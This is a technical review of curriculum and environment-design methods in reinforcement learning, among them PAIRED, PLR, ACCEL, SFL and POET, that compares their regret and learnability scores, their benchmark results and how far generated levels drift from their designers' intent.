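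Mead and colleagues address the delayed reward by generating each part of a level only when the student is about to observe it. The generator then receives reward throughout the episode and avoids the noise from parts of the level that the student never visits. They drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the student's predictions of its return. In their experiments, this approach matched or beat methods that select from random levels, whereas earlier learned generators had tended to do worse than those methods. The advantage was largest in large environments.

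### When the worst regret cannot fall

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that even if training reaches a minimax regret policy, the student may still do poorly on most levels. The paper's example adds two T-shaped mazes to the level space. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other, and the student cannot observe which maze it is in. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong end earns −1. The best the student can do is guess, which earns 0 on average. A policy made for either maze alone would earn 1, so the student's regret is 1 on both, and no training can reduce it.

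Ordinary mazes in this example give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so regret there never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will therefore always choose the T-mazes. A student that guesses in the T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze is still a minimax regret policy, because its largest regret is 1 and no policy can have a lower maximum. The first theorem does not exclude this outcome, since no single policy succeeds on both T-mazes. PAIRED's regret estimate wouldn't prevent it either, because one lucky guess raises the antagonist's best return to 1.

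Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Once the student has reached minimax regret, their method fixes the student's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in the levels the adversary chose. It then removes those levels, looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret on the rest, and repeats the process until it has covered the whole level space. They prove that each round preserves the original guarantee and never increases the worst regret on the remaining levels. They call the resulting policy a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy, and their algorithm for finding it ReMiDi.

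One test of ReMiDi is a game with 64 levers, where the correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1. The adversary can reveal or hide the answer, and hiding it multiplies the rewards by ten. Guessing then gives a regret of about 19.7, whereas pulling the wrong lever when the answer is visible gives a regret of only 2. A standard method, which collects high-regret levels, trained its student almost exclusively on levels with hidden answers. That student failed when the answer was visible, while ReMiDi's student was always right. When the answer was hidden, both succeeded about once in 64 attempts. Both students satisfied minimax regret, so only a test on levels with visible answers could tell them apart.

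ReMiDi also did better with simulated robots. The levels included both ordinary walking tasks and tasks where the robot had to guess a hidden action. On undisturbed walking, a four-legged robot trained with ReMiDi scored 257 on average, compared with −50 for the standard method.

Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to contain regret that no agent can remove, and they say stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They think inaccurate regret estimates have partly protected existing methods from stagnation, and they expect the problem to matter more as the estimates improve. ReMiDi also requires knowing which sequences of observations and actions can occur in which levels, and its guarantee still requires training to reach an equilibrium in several games in a row.

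## How do replay and editing methods choose the next level, and do they choose well?

Many of PAIRED's difficulties come from training an adversary. Replay methods avoid this by drawing levels at random and choosing which ones the student should practise on again.

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) is the basic version. It keeps a buffer of a few thousand levels, each with a score that estimates how much the student could still learn from it. Before each episode, the program either generates a new random level or replays one from the buffer, favouring levels with high scores and levels it has not replayed for a while. After the student trains on the level, the program updates the level's score and keeps only the highest-scoring levels in the buffer.

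Suppose one random maze in 500 contains a real corridor. Under domain randomization, the student gets such a maze about once every 500 episodes. PLR can store the first one it finds and replay it dozens of times.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) treats PLR and PAIRED as one family of methods. Every method in it has a generator that makes levels, and some also have a curator that selects among levels already made. PAIRED has a learned generator and no curator, while PLR has a random generator and a curator. A curator can react faster than PAIRED's generator, because a new score changes the choice of levels immediately, while the generator changes only through gradual updates to its network. In a car-racing game, random tracks had few sharp turns, but the ones a curator picked looked more like real Formula 1 circuits.

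### Why training on less data can help

The original PLR came without a guarantee like PAIRED's. Jiang and colleagues derived one by modelling training as a game between the student and two teachers. A curator that always picks the level with the highest regret supplies a share c of the training levels, and a random generator supplies the rest. At a Nash equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret exceeds the smallest possible value by at most

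2 × (B⁺ − B⁻) × (1 − c),

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. In the maze, returns lie between 0 and 1. If half the levels come from the curator, the bound is 1, which is useless because regret there never exceeds 1 anyway. At c = 0.95 the bound is 0.1, and at c = 1 it is zero, so the student plays a minimax regret policy.

The bound depends on c because the student learns to raise its average return over all its training levels. For example, heading straight for the goal works in most random mazes but fails in mazes with long corridors. If half the training mazes are random, a student can gain more from this habit than it loses. When every training maze comes from the curator, the student faces only an opponent that maximises regret, as in PAIRED's second theorem.

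PLR still needs random levels to refill its buffer. Robust PLR lets the student play each new level to score it, but updates the student's policy only on replayed levels. Jiang and colleagues report that the student did better on unfamiliar mazes and racing tracks than under the original PLR, even though it trained on less data.

The proof assumes a curator that can find the highest-regret level in the whole level space. In practice, the curator estimates regret and chooses from a buffer of randomly found levels, so a bad estimate can undo the benefit.

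### Two stand-ins for regret

PLR has no antagonist to measure the student against, so it compares the student's returns with predictions of those returns. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms, including PPO, already train a network called the critic to make such predictions. V(oₜ) is the return that the critic predicts from step t onward, given the observation oₜ. The one-step prediction error is

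δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ),

which is positive when a step goes better than the critic predicted. Positive value loss (PVL) adds up the errors from each step onward, sets negative totals to zero, and averages over the T steps of the episode:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 ).

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later errors. The original PLR used the absolute value of these totals, so it also gave high scores to levels where the agent did worse than predicted. Jiang and colleagues replaced that score because it does not generally correspond to regret and can favour erratic policies.

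Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses the best return the student has ever had on the level, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(oₜ) ).

The table below applies both scores to three mazes, using invented numbers. Each success gives a return of 0.9, the highest possible, and γ and λ are both 1. At every step, the accurate critic predicts the student's average return on the current maze. The flat critic always predicts 0.5 because it can't distinguish between the mazes.

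| Maze | Success rate | True regret | PVL, accurate critic | MaxMC, accurate critic | PVL, flat critic | MaxMC, flat critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Solved half the time | 50% | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

With an accurate critic, both scores are highest for the maze that the student solves half the time. The unsolved maze scores zero because the student has never shown that a better return is possible there. With the flat critic, PVL ranks the mazes in the reverse order of their true regret, and MaxMC gives the mastered and half-solved mazes the same score. This kind of error is plausible when the critic sees only a small patch of the grid.

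### ACCEL edits the levels it keeps

Replay alone can only choose from randomly sampled levels, and in a large level space, few of these may suit a skilled student. Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL), the 2022 method compared with POET earlier, addresses this by editing levels that already have high scores.

ACCEL starts with very simple levels, such as empty rooms or nearly flat courses. The student plays them without learning, and the program stores those with a high enough PVL. It then repeats the following steps:

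1. Take a level from the buffer and train the student on it.
2. Copy the level and make a few random edits. In a maze, these add or remove walls or move the goal. On a walking course, an edit raises or lowers one of eight terrain parameters by a fixed amount.
3. Let the student play the edited copy without learning from it.
4. Score both levels, and keep each one only if its score is high enough.

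A level that the student has mastered should drop out, and a promising edited copy can replace it and be edited in turn. Small changes can therefore build up over dozens of generations. Unlike POET, ACCEL does not reward novelty.

In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder and colleagues base level editing on the assumption that regret varies smoothly across the level space, so levels that differ by a few edits have similar regret. This can't hold everywhere, because one extra wall can block the only route to a goal and reduce the regret to zero. The researchers also show three edited copies of one maze that look alike from the start but require the student to go in different directions, and suggest that this variety helps prevent overfitting. In practice, their method, ACCEL, probably only needs enough edits to preserve high regret, because it can discard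 the rest.

The researchers also tested four saved versions of a student on successive generations of one maze. All four could solve the 27th generation, but only the two latest versions got a high return on the 63rd. In this lineage at least, the mazes became harder as the student improved. But when the researchers trained an editor to raise PVL, students trained with its edits did slightly worse on test mazes than students trained with random edits. The difference is within the noise, but there is no evidence here that optimizing PVL more strongly would help.

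### What the comparison with POET rests on

Parker-Holder and colleagues give two figures for the share of POET's training samples that ACCEL needs to produce levels of comparable complexity. The figure given earlier, less than 0.05%, comes from their introduction. In their section on the two-legged walker, they give less than 0.5%, based on 2.07 billion time steps for ACCEL. POET's maximum of 258 million episodes, at up to 2,000 steps each, comes to about 516 billion steps, and 2.07 billion is 0.4% of that. The larger figure therefore seems to be right, and it is still a very large reduction.

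Parker-Holder and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that ACCEL's levels are comparable in complexity to POET's. They first took the 100 levels with the highest estimated regret at three points in training and kept those the student had solved. Many of these had obstacles about as large as those on POET's courses. They then trained ten students on the five-parameter terrain that POET used and sorted the levels in ACCEL's buffer by POET's difficulty thresholds. The share of extremely challenging levels rose throughout training.

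But ACCEL's buffer can include levels the student hasn't solved, while POET's results count only solved courses. On new, extremely challenging courses, ACCEL's students succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% for robust PLR. The researchers also tested the students on terrain generated with the settings of six of POET's hardest courses. The average success rate ranged from 0 to 12% across the six, and nine of the ten students solved at least one of them at least once in 100 attempts. This test was harder than POET's because ACCEL's students faced new terrain on every attempt, while each POET walker had practised on one fixed course. Overall, the results show that ACCEL can generate levels like POET's with a small fraction of the computation, but not that one student masters them.

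In an ablation from the same paper, students trained with robust PLR had an average return of 102.5 across six test terrains. ACCEL reached 140.9 when its starting levels came from the full range of difficulty, and 202.8 when they were easy. So about 62 points of its 100-point advantage over PLR came from the easy start and 38 from editing. In mazes, the easy start made hardly any difference. The paper includes no test of domain randomization on easy terrain, so we can't tell from these results how well an easy start would do without any curation.

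### Do the scores find useful levels?

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether PVL and MaxMC select the levels they should. In JaxNav, their main test bed, a simulated wheeled robot must reach a goal on a cluttered map using distance readings from a laser scanner. They ran their best student trained with PLR and MaxMC on random maps and sorted 2,500 of these into ten equal bins by success rate, from never solved to always solved. They then ran the student on every map again, with ten parallel copies of 512 steps each, and compared each map's PVL and MaxMC scores with its success rate.

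The paper concludes that the scores correlate with success rate and not with regret, but the correlations are modest. MaxMC rose slightly with success rate and was unrelated to whether the student solved a map only some of the time. PVL was slightly higher for such maps, but it varied so much that many mastered maps scored just as high. This part of the study covers only one student.

The contents of the buffers are stronger evidence. Averaged over training and three random seeds, students solved the levels in PLR's buffer about 85% of the time and those in ACCEL's buffer 94% to 97% of the time. In both buffers, the median level had a success rate of at least 95%. The methods therefore spent much of training on levels the students had already mastered.

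Rutherford and colleagues suspect the critic is the cause. It has to predict returns from laser readings that cover only the area around the robot, and these may look much the same on an easy map and a hard one. The flat critic in the table above fails for the same reason.

Regret worked well as a score when the researchers could approximate it closely. In one experiment, they allowed only solvable maps and scored each by one minus the success rate, which is close to true regret. This was the only alternative that matched their own method on both of their single-robot tests. When they also allowed impossible maps, the score did badly because those maps always ranked highest. This supports the theory behind regret-based methods, but in many environments nobody can easily check which levels are solvable.

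### Sampling for Learnability

Their own method replaces estimated regret with learnability, defined as

p(1 − p),

where p is the student's success rate on a level. Learnability is 0 for levels the student always or never solves, 0.09 at a success rate of 90%, and 0.25, the maximum, at 50%. We can read p as the chance that the student has a success to learn from, and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. The product is also the variance of a win-or-lose outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the student is.

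In the table's simplified mazes, PVL with an accurate critic equals 0.9 × p(1 − p), so it would rank levels exactly as learnability does. Learnability has the advantage of not needing a critic, since the program computes it by counting successes.

The method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), works in rounds. In the JaxNav experiments, each round starts with 5,000 random maps. The student plays them for 2,000 time steps without learning, and the program keeps the 100 with the highest learnability. The student then trains on these maps for 50 updates. After that, the program discards them and builds a new list, so no level stays in use because of a score from an earlier round.

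The levels that SFL selected had an average learnability of 0.22, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers. The success rate on SFL's levels was 59%. With four robots on each map, SFL outperformed every other method, while PLR and ACCEL did no better than random levels. With one robot, all methods had similar average success on random solvable maps, but SFL did better on the hardest ones. Results were similar in the small maze, where most methods also did about equally well on hand-designed test levels. SFL also beat PLR and domain randomization on XLand-Minigrid, a set of grid-world tasks with varying rules.

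Further experiments suggest that the score accounts for much of the gain. PLR and ACCEL improved when Rutherford and colleagues replaced MaxMC with learnability. A cruder score, which treated all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 100% as equally good, did worse than learnability but still beat the existing methods on JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from excluding levels that the student always or never solves.

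SFL has no equilibrium guarantee like that of robust PLR. In the small maze, half of its training levels were random, and this did slightly better than training on selected levels alone. The theory behind robust PLR instead supports training only on selected levels.

The extra play takes little time if the simulator is fast. In the small maze, finding learnable levels took 2.2 seconds of a 37.9-second round, with up to 25,000 environments running in parallel on a graphics processor. On a slow simulator or a physical robot, it could take too long to be practical. SFL also samples levels at random, so it has the same difficulty as PLR in a very large level space.

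Rutherford and colleagues limit their claims to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. Luck is a problem for learnability, as it is for regret. A student that guesses in the two T-shaped mazes described earlier succeeds half the time, so both mazes would keep the maximum learnability forever, even though the student has nothing more to learn from them.

### Curriculum or easy start?

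Most of these comparisons used mazes and two-dimensional walkers. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing levels on five simulated four-legged robots. They also tested an easy start without any curation, the control missing from the ACCEL study.

A level in the benchmark is a patch of terrain with eight parameters, such as slope, stair height and gap width. Its difficulty, d, runs from 0 for flat ground to 1 for the terrain as originally drawn. At d = 0.1, all slopes and heights are a tenth of their original size. All methods trained the same kind of student, with five random seeds for each method and robot, for a total of 350 runs. One robot, W01-TEK, trained for 300 million time steps and the others for a billion. An attempt counted as a success if the robot never fell and covered a set distance.

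Three of the methods are forms of domain randomization. The standard one draws levels at full difficulty, the easy one uses only difficulty d = 0.1, and the mixed one picks d at random between 0 and 1. The terrain curriculum, common in robotics research, adjusts d according to the student's performance. It assigns a fixed terrain to each group of 32 simulated robots, raises d by 0.1 whenever at least half the group succeeds, and lowers it by 0.1 if the robots cover too little ground.

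The table gives average success rates, in percent, for three of the robots. "Random" means 2,048 random levels at d = 0.25. "Held-out" means seven types of structured terrain, such as staircases and trenches, that no method used for training.

| Method | W01-TEK: random | W01-TEK: held-out | Go1: random | Go1: held-out | Barkour: random | Barkour: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, full difficulty | 84.5 | 52.5 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
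| Domain randomization, easy | 90.2 | 55.4 | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Domain randomization, mixed | 89.9 | 58.5 | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| Terrain curriculum | 87.7 | 58.9 | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| Robust PLR with PVL | 86.9 | 55.1 | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| Robust PLR with learnability | 86.3 | 55.9 | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 90.5 | 57.5 | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
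| PAIRED | 81.7 | 50.4 | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

On random test levels, most of the gain comes from starting on easy terrain. Domain randomization on easy terrain did about as well as ACCEL on W01-TEK and better on Go1 and Barkour, without a buffer, scores or edits. The test levels at d = 0.25 favour this method somewhat, because they are closer to its training terrain than to full-difficulty terrain. But training on full difficulty was not among the best methods for any robot, even on full-difficulty test levels.

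On held-out terrain, however, ACCEL beat easy domain randomization on all five robots, by 2 to 10 percentage points, and beat the mixed version on four of them, by 2.6 to 6 points. Easy training thus produces a student that copes with mild random terrain, but ACCEL helps more on unfamiliar kinds of terrain.

Robust PLR and full-difficulty domain randomization draw from the same levels, so comparing them isolates the effect of curation. On random terrain, curation raised success from 34.9% to 45.9% on Go1 and from 20.9% to 33.5% on Barkour. It made no significant difference on the other three robots.

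The benchmark's results are mixed on which score is best. In robust PLR with Barkour, learnability did better than PVL on held-out terrain, but the two were close on random levels. When two versions of ACCEL differed only in their score, learnability was ahead by 8.8 points on Barkour's random levels and behind by 7.4 on W01-TEK's. Gilewicz and colleagues gave the critic a scan of the terrain's height so that it could distinguish levels, which may have removed much of the weakness that Rutherford and colleagues found in PVL. They also kept PLR's long-lived buffer instead of rebuilding the list each round, so they did not test SFL in its original form.

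For each robot and each of four test sets, Gilewicz and colleagues identified the best method and every method not significantly worse. The terrain curriculum was in this top group in 13 of 20 cases and ACCEL in 11. Full-difficulty domain randomization and robust PLR with PVL were never in it. The terrain curriculum relies on a difficulty scale, which people can define for terrain but would be harder to define for mazes.

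These rankings are provisional. Each rests on five seeds, and the researchers did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Students on Go1 and Barkour were still improving when training ended, and some runs on Go2 never learned to walk. On Spot's random levels, all fourteen methods were within 3.8 points of each other.

### A generator that tests its student

Another recent approach brings back a learned generator but gives it more information about the student. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, introduce a method called SHED, in which the teacher is itself a reinforcement-learning agent. Before choosing a level, it receives the student's scores on a fixed set of 10 to 15 evaluation levels. The student then trains on the chosen level and takes the evaluation again. The teacher's reward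 is

Σᵢ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) − η × cv,

where pᵢ and pᵢ′ are the student's scores on evaluation level i before and after training. The term cv measures how unevenly the improvement is spread over the levels, and η sets the size of that penalty. Each step of the teacher's training requires a whole period of student training, so SHED also uses a generative model to produce artificial examples of how students change.

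Li and colleagues allowed each student only 50 training levels. Under this limit, SHED outperformed ACCEL, PAIRED and domain randomization on a lunar-landing game, the two-legged walker and a maze. SHED's teacher first needed about 2,500 levels of experience with earlier students, so the method makes most sense when many students will use the same teacher. The limit also puts ACCEL at a disadvantage, because its edits need many generations to build up. Each student received 1,000 updates, compared with 30,000 in ACCEL's original walker experiments.

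SHED depends on a small, fixed test set during training. Li and colleagues justify the set's size by assuming that small changes to a level barely change the student's performance, a smoothness assumption similar to ACCEL's. If the student reaches the maximum score on every level in the set, no new training level can raise its scores, and the teacher has no signal for which training would still help.

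### When the training distribution barely moves

The quality of the score also determines how much the training distribution p_t drifts. Replay cannot create levels, so PLR only reweights the levels that the random generator produces. If the scores are mostly noise, the weights are close to arbitrary and p_t stays near the domain randomization distribution. If the scores favour mastered levels, p_t lags behind the student's progress. In both cases, a fixed test set may remain similar to the training levels simply because the curator chooses levels poorly.

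Editing allows the distribution of levels to move further, but the levels don't necessarily become harder for the student. In the JaxNav experiments, ACCEL's maps tended to have the most walls, because its edits could keep adding them, but they required little complicated steering and the students solved nearly all of them. SFL's maps had about the same number of walls and route lengths as PLR's, but many more corners. Measuring drift by counting walls would therefore show a large change under ACCEL, even though the students gained little from it, and almost no difference between PLR and SFL, even though the choice of maps mattered a great deal there.

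## How far do generated levels move from what designers had in mind?

A generator can change its levels a great deal and still produce only what its designer expected. Levels can be unanticipated in several ways. A known parameter may reach a larger value than before, such as a wider gap in an obstacle course. The parameters may allow an arrangement that nobody drew, as when scattered wall tiles line up into a corridor. Or a level may contain a kind of obstacle, goal or rule that nobody had thought of. Most of the drift that researchers have measured is growth in known parameters, which is the easiest kind to measure.

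### Larger stumps and wider gaps

POET's obstacle courses can be compared with a public standard called Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a difficult course for the same two-legged walker. It is part of OpenAI Gym, a collection of reinforcement-learning environments. Wang and colleagues set the thresholds for POET's "extremely challenging" class above that course's values on all three measures.

| Parameter | Hardcore course | Extremely challenging, at least | Ratio | Highest value POET may use |
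|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height (top of range) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Gap width (top of range) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Roughness | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10.0 |

The figures for stumps and gaps are the upper ends of ranges, so a course in this class must allow gaps 6.0 wide but may also contain much narrower ones.

POET starts from flat ground and builds up to difficult courses in small steps. The first mutation that adds gaps allows widths of up to 0.8, and each later mutation changes that limit by 0.4. A line of descent therefore needs at least 14 generations to reach a limit of 6.0. Harder courses also took longer to solve. After creating a course, POET needed on average 638 iterations to solve a challenging one, 1,180 for a very challenging one and 2,178 for an extremely challenging one.

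Wang and colleagues also define a distance between two courses A and B:

d(A, B) = (1/√5) × ‖(e(A) − e(B)) / e(Max)‖.

Here e lists five numbers: the roughness, and the lower and upper limits for gaps and for stumps. Max is a reference course with a roughness of 8, gaps of 8 and stumps of 3. Dividing by its values puts all five numbers on one scale, where flat ground is at distance 1 from the reference course. With the lower limits set to zero, the Hardcore course is 0.35 from flat ground, and a course that just meets all three thresholds is 0.55 from flat ground. These two courses are 0.26 apart, almost entirely because of the gaps and the roughness, since the second course's stumps are barely taller.

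The success rates of ACCEL's students give a rough idea of difficulty, which distance between parameters does not measure. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, ACCEL students trained on the same five parameters solved the Hardcore course in 65% of attempts, compared with the 12% mentioned earlier for new extremely challenging courses, POET's hardest class. Students trained with robust PLR solved the Hardcore course in 21% of attempts, also far more often than they solved the hardest class. For these students at least, POET's hardest class is much harder than the Hardcore course.

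All of this growth is in known parameters, within limits that people set. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system can eventually "max out" the difficulty. The walker's body is also a limit, since its fixed legs can only jump so far.

The growth in POet may have been less spontaneous than it appears, because the original novelty measure rewarded unusual parameter values, which pushes them towards their extremes. However, the growth also appeared under PATA-EC and in ACCEL, so it does not depend on that reward.

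### Mazes that nobody drew

In the maze, Dennis and colleagues tracked the number of wall pieces, the distance from start to goal and the length of the shortest route. PAIRED's mazes began with few walls and short routes, then gained more walls and longer routes during training. Under domain randomization, these measures stayed level or varied at random. Agents trained against a minimax adversary kept solving mazes with routes about as short as those solved by agents trained with domain randomization.

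PAIRED's solved routes averaged about 15 steps. Two tiles picked at random in an empty 13-by-13 grid are about 9 steps apart, and opposite corners are 24 steps apart, so PAIRED's routes were longer than random placement would usually give. They were still far shorter than the longest routes the parameters allow. With the same materials, a person could force a route of 72 steps by using 48 pieces to build four straight walls across the grid, with openings at alternating ends.

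Some of the growth could also come from how the researchers counted impossible mazes, which they recorded as having a route of length zero. If half of a generator's mazes are impossible and the rest have routes of 14 steps, its average is 7. Once it stops making impossible mazes, the average doubles, though the routes in solvable mazes are no longer than before. The length of solved routes avoids this problem, but Dennis and colleagues also chose the settings for each method that gave the longest solved routes in the last fifth of training. The comparison is fair because they did this for every method. However, the curves show what PAIRED can do when tuned for complexity, and the students in the transfer tests were trained with different settings.

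ACCEL's mazes started as empty rooms, while the random generator behind domain randomization and PLR could place up to 60 wall pieces from the beginning. ACCEL still ended with significantly more walls and longer routes than the other methods. In a 7-by-7 grid where touching lava ends the episode, ACCEL's levels started without lava but soon had more of it than levels from the methods that placed up to 20 lava tiles at random.

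A level with more walls or lava tiles only has more of something the designers already included, and the count doesn't show how the pieces are arranged. Fifty wall pieces can form a heap of rubble or a system of corridors. Longer routes are better evidence of new arrangements because their length depends on where the walls stand, although a generator can also lengthen a route by moving the goal further away.

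The most direct evidence comes from the mazes themselves. Dennis and colleagues observe that the small patch a PAIRED student receives often looks like part of a real maze, though nobody gave the system the idea of a maze. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* likewise describes ACCEL's mazes as more structured than those of the other methods. In both cases, people supplied the parts and the system arranged them. However, both judgements rest on a few pictures, and neither paper measures structure itself.

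### How the encoding limits the drift

The encoding is the rule that turns a list of numbers, or some other description, into a level. It determines which levels a generator can produce, however long it runs.

Generated levels are most limited when the generator can vary only a few hand-picked parameters. The five-parameter version of the walking course has no parameter for stairs, so editing can't produce a staircase. Students that ACCEL trained on that version succeeded in 12% of attempts on a course made of stairs, compared with 44% on stumps, 61% on gaps and 73% on rough ground. Their lack of practice on stairs need not explain the whole difference, since stairs may simply be harder for this walker.

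*Enhanced POET* loosened this limit by generating terrain with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that computes a shape from coordinates. The CPPN takes a horizontal position x and returns the height of the ground there. The program builds a course by running the network at successive positions from left to right.

Each node in the network applies a simple function, such as a sine, a square or an S-shaped curve. The first networks have no hidden nodes, so they often produce flat or sloping ground. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then changes the weights and adds or removes nodes and connections. A network that computes 0.2x produces a steady slope, and one that computes sin(x) produces regular hills. Adding a node that squares x before the sine is applied gives sin(x²), whose hills get closer together towards the right. A few more nodes can produce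 ground that nobody has a name for, without anyone having to list obstacle types.

Wang and colleagues describe walkers that crossed ground as irregular as old lava flows and braced themselves for landing after long falls. The family tree of one run's first 100 courses has several deep branches, so the courses did not all follow a single line of increasing difficulty. To choose twelve courses to publish from one run, the researchers began with flat ground and kept adding whichever course was furthest from those already chosen. This is a sensible way to show the range of a run, but it means the published examples show the variety at its best rather than what a typical course looks like.

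The ground in these courses takes shapes that their designers could not have listed. Wang and colleagues say that CPPNs can in theory express any landscape at any resolution, but this is true only of landscapes with a single height at each position. These networks can't produce tunnels, overhangs or moving platforms. The walker's body, its reward and the finish line at the right-hand end also stay the same.

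The richer encoding makes drift harder to measure. CPPN terrain has no parameter for stump height, so researchers can no longer place a course on the scale that includes the Hardcore course. PATA-EC still gives a distance between courses, but that distance can change. Wang and colleagues therefore also count the new courses that a run creates and solves. This total levelled off with the hand-picked parameters but kept rising with CPPNs.

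A generator can vary the task as well as the level. In their first paper, Wang and colleagues argued that environments' reward functions must eventually change too, and suggested encoding the reward along with the terrain, but left this for future work. In a maze, the generator would produce both a layout and an instruction, such as to fetch a key and then open a door.

The task and the maze in such a pair have to fit each other. Suppose a task needs three objects and a random maze contains each of them half the time, independently. Then only one pair in eight has everything the task requires, and some of those may still lack a route. Varying the task enlarges the level space but also raises the share of useless levels, so the choice of levels matters more. XLand-Minigrid has varying rules of this kind.

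The widest encoding in current use is a programming language. *Dreaming in Code* is part of recent work in which a language model writes environments as code. A program can define a new kind of object, or a rule that doors close after ten steps, without a parameter for either. In principle, code can describe almost any environment that the simulator can run, but the range in practice is probably much narrower. The model is likely to write variations on games in its training data, and a program that crashes or poses an impossible task is no use to the student. The range then depends less on the encoding than on what the model tends to write and which programs pass the checks.

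### Novelty in the student's experience

A level can have a new layout without requiring anything new of the student, for example when the only walls that moved are in a corner the student never enters. Researchers can therefore measure novelty by state-action coverage, which is based on the states the student visits and the actions it takes there. CENIE, a method by Teoh and colleagues, takes this approach.

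In its simplest form, the program first estimates p(s, a), the probability of finding the student in state s taking action a, from its experience on past levels. The student then plays the new level θ for T steps, and the program computes

novelty(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(sₜ, aₜ).

The rarer a pair was in the past, the more it adds to this sum. The example below uses invented numbers and only three kinds of pair.

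| Situation and action | Share in past levels | Share in maze A | Share in maze B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps forward in the open | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Turns at a wall | 9% | 9% | 40% |
| Turns back from a dead end | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| **Novelty** | | **0.36** | **1.48** |

Maze A may have all its walls in new places, but the student does the same things there as before. Maze B is much more novel because the student often turns and meets dead ends. A measure based on wall positions could easily rank Maze A as the more novel of the two.

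Unlike PATA-EC, this measure needs only one student, and it applies to hand-picked parameters, CPPN terrain and code. However, it covers only the parts of a level that the student reaches. If a student gets stuck in the first room of a maze, the maze will score as familiar even if the second room contains a new kind of puzzle. An erratic student's unusual actions also raise the score of an ordinary maze. High novelty doesn't guarantee that the student can learn anything, so a generator would have to combine it with a score such as regret or learnability.

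The scores also change as the student trains. Once it has spent a while among dead ends, p rises for those pairs and maze B loses much of its novelty, though the maze is the same. This makes the measure useful for choosing the next training level, but less useful for measuring drift over a whole run, unless the researchers keep one early estimate of p as a fixed reference.

### Is it only re-weighting?

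A sceptic can object that none of these generators departs from what its designer intended. The designer fixes the level space Θ before training, and the training distribution stays within it, so drift only moves probability from some levels to others. Domain randomization over the whole space already gives every level some chance of appearing.

This is correct as far as it goes, and Wang and colleagues concede much of it. They say the original encoding gradually runs out of new courses, and they expect even CPPN terrain to reach a point where the walker can physically cross nothing new. The staircase shows that a better generator can't make up for a missing parameter, and that a student may fail on something its designer forgot to include. People who judge a system by how far its levels have moved should therefore first ask what Θ contains.

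But a maze can be possible under random placement and still be too unlikely to appear in practice. Suppose a program places exactly 50 wall pieces at random on the 169 tiles of the maze. A straight wall across the grid with a single opening appears in about one in 29,000 mazes. Four such walls with openings at alternating ends, which force the 72-step route described above, appear in about one in 10³⁷, so a student trained by domain randomization will never meet that maze. If a generator made it common, the sceptic could still call the change re-weighting, but the student would be facing a new kind of maze.

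The results on hand-designed mazes suggest that such changes matter. PAIRED and domain randomization drew on the same level space, but their students practised on different arrangements of the same parts. PAIRED's students solved 40% of their trials in Labyrinth and 18% in Maze, the two layouts that no student trained on random mazes could solve.

A designer can choose an encoding without knowing everything it contains. For example, there are finitely many programs of up to a thousand characters, so a generator that writes such programs also works within a bounded space. The objection would apply to it too, but it would be odd to conclude that its designer had anticipated all of those programs. The less a designer knows about what an encoding contains, the less they can infer from its bounds about what the student will meet.

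Wang and colleagues consider a different doubt, that POET might be little more than a random walk through the level space. They cite the walkers' skills, and the failure of ordinary training on the late courses, as evidence against this. That is a fair reply for the courses POET solved, but the direction of the drift is still unpredictable, and they accept that nobody can know in advance what a given run will find. Anyone who has to pick test levels before the run starts can read the limits of every parameter from the encoding, but can't work out from it which arrangements the student will be practising on by the end.

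## Why does a test set fixed at the start come to say less?

Researchers have to choose a fixed test set before they know where the generator will take the training levels. Over a long run, we may learn less and less about the student from its score on those levels. We call this loss staleness, and it has four separate causes:

- **Saturation:** scores come so close to the maximum that they no longer separate one agent from another.
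- **Coverage:** the test contains few or none of the kinds of level that the student now practises on.
- **Selection:** researchers use the test levels to choose their settings, which raises the scores more than it improves the agents.
- **Content:** the levels test only the skills that their authors thought of.

Of these problems, only coverage requires the training distribution to change. Saturation requires only that agents improve, and selection requires only that people use the score to make choices. Gaps in content exist from the time the test is designed, though they may not matter until the generator starts making levels that need the missing skills.

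### When nearly every attempt succeeds

Learnability, p(1−p), where p is the success rate on a level, is also the variance of the outcome of one attempt at that level. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.02 at p = 0.98.

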